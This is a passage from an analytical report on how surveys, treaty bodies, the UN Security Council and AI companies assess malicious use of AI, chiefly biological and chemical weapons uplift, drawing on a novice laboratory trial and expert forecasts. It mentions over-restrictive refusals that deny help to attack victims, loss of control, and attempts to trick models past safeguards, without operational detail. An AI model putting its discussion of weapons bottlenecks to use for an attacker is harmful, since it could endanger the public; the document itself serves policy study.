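AI's two-year rank stayed oddly stable between the first of these surveys, in the autumn of 2023, and the last, in the late summer of 2025, even though AI systems improved enormously and their use spread. If respondents in 2023 had thought serious harm was three or four years off, the two-year rank should have begun to climb by 2025. Respondents may keep moving the date back. They may also be expressing their growing concern about AI in their scores for misinformation and cyber insecurity, or their concern about other risks may have grown just as fast. The ranks alone don't show which explanation is right, because a risk can become more worrying and still fall if concern about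 other risks grows more.

Misinformation may have lost first place in 2026 without respondents becoming any less worried about it, because economic confrontation rose from 14th in 2024 to 9th and then to 1st. That rise followed a year of arguments over tariffs, which shows how closely the two-year ranking follows the news. The news may also explain why weapons rose eight places in 2025. The World Economic Forum grouped that rise with other geopolitical fears in a period of war in Ukraine and the Middle East. The weapons entry includes engineered viruses, but respondents who scored it higher could have been thinking about Russian nuclear warheads.

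The list of risks also changed. In 2024, terrorist attacks were a separate risk and ranked 32nd of 34 over two years and last over ten. By 2026, terrorism was one of the examples in the definition of state-based armed conflict, which ranked 5th. The Forum had moved terrorism into a category that already worried people for other reasons, so the higher rank is not evidence that experts had become much more afraid of terrorists. "Cyber insecurity" became "cyber espionage and warfare" in the 2025 report and then changed back. In its account of the *Global Risks Perception Survey 2023-2024*, the Forum says that the concepts stayed "broadly consistent" when names and definitions changed, which is fair for most entries but less so for terrorism.

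The questions and the respondents also changed between surveys. For the 2024 report, respondents could choose up to five crises for the coming year from a list of 20. 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", and 9% chose the accidental or intentional release of biological agents. By 2026, respondents could choose only one of 33 risks, and 7% chose misinformation, which no longer had AI in its name. The fall from 53% to 7% is almost entirely due to the new rules. The number of respondents also went from 1,490 to just over 900 and then to 1,302, and the private sector's share fell from 48% in the first survey to 38% in the last. Small changes over the three years could easily come from differences in who answered.

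### The chapters are more alarmed than the ranks

The Forum's reports also include long chapters that draw on interviews and workshops and go well beyond the survey responses. In 2024, when AI ranked 29th over two years, the Forum predicted that AI would give states and private groups a "superhuman breadth of knowledge" for developing new tools of conflict, from malware to biological weapons. In 2025, when AI ranked 31st, the Forum warned against complacency.

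The 2026 chapter comes closest to describing malicious use as a single danger. The World Economic Forum writes that small groups may eventually have "destructive capacities once reserved for superpowers", because AI could help them design biological weapons, attack infrastructure and mass-produce disinformation. It adds that the danger is greater in countries where armies and criminal gangs are hard to tell apart, since corrupt officials may pass on weapons or secrets. The UN panel, with its non-military mandate, would have had trouble making this useful point. However, the chapter cites no study for the claim about small groups and gives no date more specific than "eventually". It uses the phrase "the ultimate threat to societies" only for loss of control to AI systems.

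A reader could accurately quote these chapters to argue that the Forum takes AI weapons seriously, or the 28th-place ranking to argue the opposite. The chapters are scenarios, some of them explicitly worst cases, and the ranks are averages of opinion, so neither does much to confirm or refute the other.

### The OECD's priority risks

In *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024), the OECD drew on its Expert Group on AI Futures to identify ten priority risks. Two of them directly concern malicious use: increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, and manipulation, disinformation and fraud, with resulting harm to democracy. The list also includes concentrated power, accidents in critical systems, and greater inequality and poverty.

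A place on this list means something different from a place in the Forum's ranking. The OECD considered only AI, so it compared cyberattacks with other harms from AI, not with heatwaves or inflation. It was also choosing subjects for government policy, so experts might give priority to a moderate risk that governments can reduce cheaply over a worse one that nobody knows how to prevent.

The two organisations agree that cyberattacks and false information are important, but the OECD groups fraud with manipulation and disinformation, while the Forum puts online fraud under cyber insecurity. A bank that wants to know how seriously experts take voice cloning would have to look under a different heading in each, and neither rates it separately.

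### Counting incidents in the news

Harms can also be compared by counting reported incidents. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor, which collects cases from news reports. This has an advantage over a survey because news reports usually describe events that someone can check. But a case is counted only if it has happened, become known and interested an editor, so some kinds of harm are more likely to be counted than others.

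Suppose that criminals commit 10,000 voice-cloning frauds a year and the press reports one in every hundred. After ten years the monitor would contain 1,000 cases. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone uses AI to release a pathogen that kills 80 million people. The monitor would have a 99% chance of containing no such case after ten years, even though the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year. The count would be a terrible way to decide which harm deserved more money, although it would be correct for both.

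The figures here are invented, but the problem affects any record of past events. Aviation authorities partly work around it by studying near misses, which are much more common than crashes. That is harder with malicious use, since police and intelligence services may keep a failed plot secret, and a company that notices a suspicious user may simply close the account. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case because they are frequent, but many victims would rather pay a ransom quietly than be named in the press.

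Trends in media counts are also difficult to interpret. If twice as many reporters cover AI, the number of recorded cases may rise without any increase in harm. Harm can also increase without a rise in recorded cases, because newspapers may lose interest as it becomes common. The first time a deepfake of a boss tricks a finance clerk into transferring a large sum, newspapers around the world will report it, but the five-hundredth case may not make the local paper. Police reports and bank losses can help correct the count for fraud. For biological weapons, there may be no cases to count, and ten years without one would be almost as likely if the yearly risk were one in 1,000 as if it were one in a million.

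## State and terrorist use: the disarmament and security bodies

General assessments of AI give little attention to secret state weapons programmes, which are even less likely to appear in the news than failed terrorist plots. The ministers in Seoul named only non-state actors when they wrote about chemical and biological weapons, and the UN's scientific panel has to leave out military AI. Diplomats deal with state weapons programmes in older institutions, mainly the UN Security Council and the bodies around the chemical and biological weapons treaties. These institutions now also consider AI, but their categories date from a time when the main worry was stockpiles and armies.

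### Purpose and capability

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention define weapons largely by purpose. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies have also used it to suffocate soldiers. Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The biological treaty applies a similar test to germs and toxins. Both treaties bind states, which promise never to develop or stockpile such weapons and must forbid people on their territory to do so.

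AI assessments mostly measure what a model can do and how much it helps someone, so they can reach the opposite conclusion from the treaty about the same event. If a pesticide company uses a powerful model to plan the production of a very poisonous ingredient, the treaty allows it as long as the purpose is genuine, but an AI evaluator would worry because the same ability could help an attacker. If an army fills shells with nerve agent using a method from the 1940s and has a chatbot translate the invoices, it commits about as serious a breach of the treaty as a government can, but the chatbot provides almost no uplift.

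Purpose is the better guide to guilt, but capability can be measured before anyone has formed a plan. Even so, a developer that tests capabilities cannot see what a customer intends. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue told the Security Council in September 2026 that his company had relied on a Chinese model to help fend off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. The American developers presumably meant those restrictions to stop hackers, but refusing all questions about an attack also denies help to its victims.

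Responsibility is harder to assign when a private company supplies the help. Both treaties forbid a state to assist anyone in making the banned weapons. If a government lets a company sell a model with poor safeguards, and a foreign sect uses the model to make a nerve agent, the government has probably not assisted the sect unless it knew what the sect was doing. It might still have neglected its duty to control what happens on its territory, but the drafters were not thinking of chatbots, and the treaties give no standard for judging one.

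### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its scientific advisers discussed AI at a workshop in 2017, six years before the Bletchley summit. In 2025, a working group of 15 experts from 14 countries spent a year on the subject. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work and China hosted one of the meetings, so technical cooperation was still possible while governments were quarrelling about AI elsewhere. Unlike the UN's scientific panel, the group could make recommendations, and it made 16 in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

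Much of the group's concern is about software that plans how to make a molecule. A chemist enters the target, and the program works backwards to simpler ingredients and suggests the reactions that connect them. This planning used to require long experience, especially when a reaction failed or had to work on a larger scale. The group concluded that AI can reduce the time and expertise needed for it. Someone making a nerve agent would still need the ingredients, the equipment and a way to buy both, and a route that looks plausible may fail in the lab.

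Automated laboratories could weaken some of those obstacles too. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The working group cites a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. A customer of one of these might never buy a suspicious chemical or own a fume cupboard, so authorities who watch for such purchases would see only part of the activity. The provider would then be best placed to check on the customer. The group suggests that providers of these tools verify their users' identities, screen for attempts to design banned chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

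This is largely a warning about where the technology is heading. The group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. It deliberately avoided speculative, long-term possibilities, and it mostly recommends continued monitoring.

The working group uses "misuse" to cover harm from carelessness, ignorance or lack of skill, as well as harm by a "nefarious actor". This broad definition is a little surprising from advisers to a treaty that depends so heavily on purpose, under which a student who makes something lethal by mistake has not made a chemical weapon. But it is practical, because officials will want to know that a model has been giving instructions for making toxic gas before they find out why anyone asked.

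The group also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. It suggests four:

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- a user sends unusual queries to a chemical design platform
- a user makes sensitive requests through an anonymous connection
- someone rapidly develops new ingredients for which there is no obvious need

These signs would work much better against a private group than against an army. Government chemists can install open-source planning software on their own computers, where no outside company sees their queries, and they don't need anonymous connections. They can also say that almost any purchase is for defensive research. The authorities who are supposed to notice the signs work for governments, so a state with a secret programme would have to report itself. The OPCW's international inspectors are the answer to that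 problem, but a list of suspicious queries adds little to what they can do.

The working group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thought the organisation could contribute to standards for certifying AI tools. Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the organisation's own use of AI, for example to process states' declarations or train inspectors. In one of these, the group suggests using AI to find unlisted relatives of known chemical warfare agents, thousands of which may be similarly lethal, and ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients. The treaty's test of purpose already forbids such chemicals as weapons, but inspectors can't easily look for chemicals that aren't listed. The results would help inspectors but would also be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to get round the lists, so the organisation would have to guard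 them closely.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW to visit laboratories or check declarations. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The treaty's scientific advice on AI has been similarly improvised. In February 2024, IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to try out a possible scientific advisory body for the treaty, with AI as the subject. The participants wanted a continuous review of AI trends and their implications for biology. That seems sensible, but the academies had organised the meeting as a trial, so no government had to act on the result.

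Even a permanent advisory body would fill only part of the gap. Its members could tell governments that a new model gives better advice on growing viruses. But the early work for a vaccine and a weapon may look much the same, so to find out which one a particular laboratory was using the model for, somebody would have to inspect it, question the staff and compare their answers with what is in the freezers. The institutions are therefore weakest on biological weapons, which several AI assessments describe most gravely. This weakness is not evidence of how likely an attack is, but governments would find it harder to settle an accusation.

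### Terrorists and the Security Council

The Security Council first met about AI in July 2023, when China compared AI to a possible "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024 (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). In September 2025, officials called for closer international scrutiny of AI at both the Council and the General Assembly (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

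The United Nations' summary of speeches at the 2025 debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, includes the claim that misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially in the military sphere, "could also pose an existential threat to humanity". This claim covers both a terrorist using a chatbot and a great power's arsenal, although the route to human extinction would be very different in each case. A press officer condensed the views of many speakers, so the summary is weak evidence of what the Council as a whole believes.

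Terrorism is a separate item on the Council's agenda. Members met on 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, and UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) predicted that briefers would focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and attack planning. These dangers are more ordinary than an engineered pathogen, and probably more frequent. But a group can fly a drone by hand and recruit through an encrypted chat without any AI, so a rise in either is weak evidence of malicious use of AI.

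The Council's members were due to adopt their first joint statement on terrorism in five years at that meeting. The negotiations had reportedly been tense, partly over which groups to mention and partly over the wording about new technology. Disagreement over which groups to mention is an old problem, because UN members have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. An assessment that counts "terrorist use of AI" therefore has to rely on a particular list of terrorists, which may include some governments' allies.

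### What companies and states told the Council

Twelve days later, on 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France called the meeting. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This argument about uplift also had a legal function, because it gave a body responsible for international peace a reason to discuss a commercial product.

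Bengio named three threats that he thought required international cooperation: "catastrophic misuse", concentration of power and loss of control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named loss of control and misuse. His example of misuse was "bioterrorists" creating biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Even in the Council, then, the leading example was a private attacker. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and a rapid system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

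Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention are already bound by such a ban, since the treaty prohibits developing these weapons with any tool. A new agreement could still bring in countries outside the treaty, or commit governments to put pressure on AI companies. His second proposal, a system that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments, is harder. Testing could show that a model is able to help with a pathogen, but not what an army was doing with its own copy. The convention has never included the means to check that kind of activity.

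Most of the reported disagreement between governments was about who should govern AI, and little was about weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted each government to build its own expertise, with cooperation limited mainly to sharing good practice. France asked for an international framework. Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

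China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that technology giants should counter misinformation and hate speech and submit to regulation by law, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In that passage he did not mention governments that spread falsehoods themselves. The United States had warned in 2023 about states that use AI to censor people. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a system that removes "misinformation" can protect voters from a foreign campaign or silence a government's critics, depending on who writes the rules.

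The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier. The UN identified control, accountability and fair access as the main themes. The count does not show how many of the 128 speakers had weapons in mind.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was more direct about states when he addressed the Council on 24 November 2026. He said that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI that helps to choose targets, and that both states and non-state armed groups could obtain such tools. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". He also listed falsehoods among the risks to peace, because warring parties cannot agree on a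 settlement if they cannot agree on what is real. This harm is different from swaying an election, and studies of voters alone would not capture it.

### Is an autonomous weapon malicious use?

If malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm, it seems to include an army sending an autonomous drone to kill enemy soldiers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* would support that reading, since Brundage and colleagues judged harm from the victim's side. That reading would make nearly every weapon that works as intended malicious, including one that a country uses to repel an invasion. Few governments would accept a term that puts their own soldiers in the same category as criminals who use voice cloning to steal.

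The laws of war draw the line elsewhere. They allow attacks on enemy soldiers, forbid attacks aimed at civilians and require precautions to spare them. No global treaty bans a weapon simply because it selects its own targets. Guterres wants one, and in November he again urged governments to begin negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons. These invented cases show how the two tests come apart:

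| Case | Did someone intend the harm? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous drone kills enemy soldiers in battle | Yes | Generally, if the army follows the laws of war |
| The army sets the same drone to kill anyone in a city district | Yes | No |
| The drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier | No | Depends on the precautions the army took |
| An AI warning system reports a missile launch that never happened, and a general orders a nuclear strike in reply | Yes, but because of a false alarm | Disputed, like much of the law on nuclear weapons |

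The third case is a malfunction, although the army meant to kill somebody. The fourth is a malfunction followed by a deliberate act, and the pressure to respond within minutes would also be a structural cause. Calling the fourth case malicious use would direct attention to the general's motives, when it would be more useful to ask about the warning system and how much time he had.

Military institutions tend to use words other than "malicious". A series of international summits that began in the Netherlands in 2023 is about "responsible" AI in the military domain. The OPCW's working group refers in passing to "the malicious use of automated weapon systems", which implies that some uses of them are not malicious. The most workable approach is probably to treat military AI as its own category, then assess separately whether a use is lawful and how much damage it could do. A lawful arms build-up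 would fall outside the malicious category but could still make a catastrophic war more likely.

Guterres worried that AI could become a "convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability. State responsibility helps here because a government answers for what its forces do, even if an algorithm picked the target. Describing a system's capabilities provides no equivalent rule, since a test that finds a targeting system 95% accurate doesn't establish who should answer for the other 5%.

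### Covert influence, and who decides

Unlike the autonomous drone, which may be both deadly and legal, a state's covert influence campaign may be illegal even though it kills nobody. Suppose an intelligence service uses a language model to pose as 1,000 citizens arguing about another country's election. This would usually count as malicious use in AI assessments, because it is deliberate and deceptive. Its legal status is much less clear. International law forbids a state to coerce another in its internal affairs, but lawyers disagree about whether lying to voters is coercion.

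Secrecy isn't a reliable test either, because a government might secretly fund truthful news for people living under censorship, or openly broadcast lies. Altman suggested a different standard when he told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. That covers open propaganda as well as fake accounts, but persuasion is a normal part of politics, and a government that is good at it will look to its rivals as if it is imposing its worldview.

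Who judges an accusation of misuse depends on the weapon. For chemical weapons, a treaty organisation and its inspectors can examine the accusation. Accusations about biological weapons formally go to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. An army's own lawyers are usually the first to judge an autonomous weapon, and a court may do so years later, if at all. No international body is responsible for ruling on influence campaigns, so accusations generally come from the target or its allies.

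An AI company often has to decide before any of these bodies does. A novelist, a market researcher, a fraudster and an intelligence officer could all send it the same request, word for word, for 1,000 believable online personalities. If the company refuses them all, it turns away some customers who have done nothing wrong. If it asks what the personalities are for, the intelligence officer can falsely claim to be writing a novel.

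## Biological and chemical weapons: grave warnings, disputed evidence

AI companies face the same problem with questions about pathogens, where misjudging who is asking could do far more harm than large numbers of fake online personas.

Biological weapons are the malicious use that assessments most often describe as catastrophic, mainly because diseases spread. An attacker needs more poisonous gas to reach more people, whereas a contagious pathogen multiplies as it passes from person to person. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads, unchecked, to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round. Real outbreaks slow down as people gain immunity, stay at home or get vaccinated. Even so, a small group could in principle cause deaths on a scale that would otherwise require an army, though whether such a pandemic could threaten humanity's survival is a separate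 question.

The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons, and for toxins and other biological agents that don't pass from person to person, although official documents usually put all of these under one heading.

### From information to mass harm

An attacker needs much more than information. The route to mass harm has roughly seven conditions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Condition | Main evidence |
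|---|---|
| Someone wants to kill on a large scale and persists | Police and intelligence work, mostly secret |
| They have the knowledge and a workable plan | Written tests of AI models; planning studies |
| They obtain materials and a laboratory | Checks on how well suppliers screen customers |
| They can do the practical work | Laboratory trials with novices |
| The result works and spreads between people | Very little, since nobody can ethically test it |
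| They release it before anyone stops them | Police and intelligence work again |
| Health services fail to contain it | Past outbreaks and emergency exercises |

An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of its chances of meeting each condition. Suppose, for illustration, that a group is determined to attack and has a one in five chance of meeting each of the other six conditions once it has met the earlier ones. It would succeed about once in 15,600 attempts. If AI gave the group perfect knowledge and changed nothing else, its overall chance would rise fivefold. If AI instead doubled its chance of meeting three of the conditions, its overall chance would rise eightfold. Modest help with several conditions can therefore matter more than expert help with one, so a test of knowledge alone can't establish how much risk AI adds.

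*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on two ways AI might contribute to biological risk: language models could supply information and plans, and specialised biological tools could help create something new. It found the existing studies nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. That criticism was reasonable in December 2024, but researchers have since produced much better evidence on two of the seven conditions, knowledge and practical work.

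### What the models know

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. Scientists mostly learn through practice how to work out why an experiment failed and what to change, so the result weakens the objection that language models only repeat what is in textbooks. The best models also approach or exceed expert scores on several other tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

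But whoever writes a test question has already done part of the work by noticing the problem, picking out the relevant details and describing them in the right technical terms. A beginner may not realise for days that anything has gone wrong, may leave out the one detail that explains it, and may not recognise a bad answer.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps such beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

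Participants worked on their own for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their tasks simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

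The AI group did look better on some partial measures. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with internet access had a 10% chance of success, AI would raise it to about 14%, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering novices, making no difference or more than doubling their success rate, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely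 for these models and tasks. The researchers turned to this analysis only after the planned one proved uninformative, so its result deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis.

The trial was also too small for its finding of "no significant difference" to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on a 6.6% completion rate.

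### Why both results can be right

The models available to the novices included the one that beat 94% of the virologists, but most of the novices couldn't use its extensive knowledge to complete an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner would have had difficulty noticing.

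People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, which suggests that access alone was not the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial could understate how much AI might help an attacker, because participants could not study the tasks at home and had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined group could spend years preparing. The trial could also overstate the help, because everyone got a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

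Other trials have had different results. Bengio and colleagues, writing before Hong and colleagues had published, called the evidence on uplift mixed. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but a newer one from Anthropic found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The studies differed in their tasks, participants and models, so one result does not by itself refute another.

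Practical skill may also become less of an obstacle. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes AI agents that could operate biological design tools and laboratory robots. It says cloud laboratories and other automated platforms are removing the need for years of hands-on training. If so, a trial in which beginners do everything by hand will miss part of the danger.

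The specialised design tools are poorly protected. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Researchers have used one such model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. For now, these tools are probably more useful to trained scientists than to novices, but chat interfaces are making them easier to use.

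### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasts cover all seven conditions at once, but they rely on people's guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

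Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

After o3 had reached that level, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%, compared with the earlier 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The estimate may have been lower because people give an impressive test result more weight when they imagine it than after it has happened. Some of the 77 may also not have heard about o3's result.

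The individual estimates behind the median varied widely. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as much. Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases as human-caused, so the 0.3% is not an estimate of malicious use alone.

The same people predicted the outcome of the trial with novices. Their median guesses were 12% for novices with the internet and 27% for those with AI, well above the real figures. The virologists were furthest off, guessing 30% and 40%. Once they knew the results, 65 of the 77 answered the question about outbreaks again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

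They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the others. In that scenario, the median risk forecast rose to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in completion rates thus roughly doubled the forecast, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several conditions and some dangerous people already have it.

The first survey suggests that precautions could greatly reduce the risk. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% in a hypothetical world where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, and at 0.4% if two precautions were in force. First, the strongest models would have to stay proprietary and resist attempts to trick them past their safeguards. Second, companies that make synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and orders. Keeping the models proprietary is a demanding requirement because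 it rules out open-weight models of the same strength.

### Safeguards ahead of proof

AI companies have adopted safeguards before the evidence is settled. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence", and called this a "precautionary approach". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the company's threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes the same protections for the next model, again "as a precautionary measure". Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off one of the company's early-warning alerts. Typical safeguards include filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers.

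A year later, Anthropic was assessing beginners and well-resourced teams separately. A model crosses the company's CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use existing chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it. The CB-2 threshold concerns well-resourced teams and novel weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

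Anthropic's assessments differ by model. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, though it was uncertain how limited. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

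The CB-1 judgments seem to conflict with the results of the trial with novices. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and about four in five studied a scientific or technical subject, so they resembled the people CB-1 describes. But they used models from mid-2025, and Mythos is considerably more capable. A model can also "significantly help" people make more progress even if they still fail. The company applies a threshold to decide on safeguards, not to estimate how many novices would succeed.

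The CB-2 threshold has changed too. The earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents. The new wording requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. If it is, staying below CB-2 is less reassuring than before.

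MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of CB-2. One of its themes is how much the finding depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

### Why better evidence is slow to arrive

The law and the danger rule out realistic experiments, so researchers rely on harmless proxy tasks, which can overstate or understate the threat. Success with a proxy overstates the threat if a dangerous pathogen is harder to handle than the harmless one. A proxy that leaves out something AI does well, such as planning a long project, understates the threat.

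Because of secrecy, the public has very little evidence on who wants such a weapon and how far they have got. When testers withhold their results, readers have to trust a conclusion they can't check. Hong and colleagues needed approval from an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts before they could publish.

Cost is also an obstacle. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid participants' time, and nine people finished the core tasks. The results came out six months after the last session, when companies had already released newer models. Repeating the trial for each new generation of models would be expensive even for governments, especially at the recommended size of about 1,600 people per group.

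Evaluators have given chemical weapons less attention than biological ones, so there is less public evidence on whether AI helps somebody make a nerve agent.

### Two descriptions of one uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel both say that nobody knows how much AI increases the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes what AI can do from the consequences. It says that AI can provide detailed, relevant information and that controlled studies and tests "suggest" it helps substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies must confirm this. According to the report, some experts think weapons development has become "somewhat easier", while others think the need for equipment, materials and practical work still holds novices back.

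The United Nations panel is more confident about the trend. It writes that studies already show AI lowering the expertise needed for "developing and deploying" engineered agents, a phrase that covers almost every step toward an attack. The knowledge tests support the claim for one part of that process. The trial with novices gives some support for another part through its results on intermediate steps, but its main result showed no improvement. "May be lowering" would have described the evidence in July 2026 more accurately.

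The panel, however, is more exact about what is missing. It wants to know under what conditions private groups could deliberately cause a pandemic, the outcome that makes the subject a priority. Bengio and colleagues spend more space on whether AI helps someone make a weapon than on what would follow. The panel's paragraph could leave a reader more alarmed about novices, although the panel did not clearly have better evidence.

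### From "cannot be ruled out" to "priority risk"

"We could not rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, not the probability of harm. A poor test rules out almost nothing, so ranking dangers by this standard alone would always put the worst-studied ones first. For example, a small trial might fail to exclude the possibility that AI gives modest help to people building a nuclear weapon in a garage, but few people would treat that result as a reason for concern.

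Hong and colleagues' interval suggests that AI models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have more than tripled a novice's success at a typical task. Whether a smaller increase deserves priority depends on how large the risk is without AI, which no uplift trial measures.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that novices would cause a pandemic with 80 million deaths with some small yearly probability, and that AI raised this probability by the same proportion as success in the trial. The extra expected deaths per year would be:

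| Yearly chance without AI | AI multiplies it by 1.42 | AI multiplies it by 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 3,400 | About 13,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 34 | About 130 |

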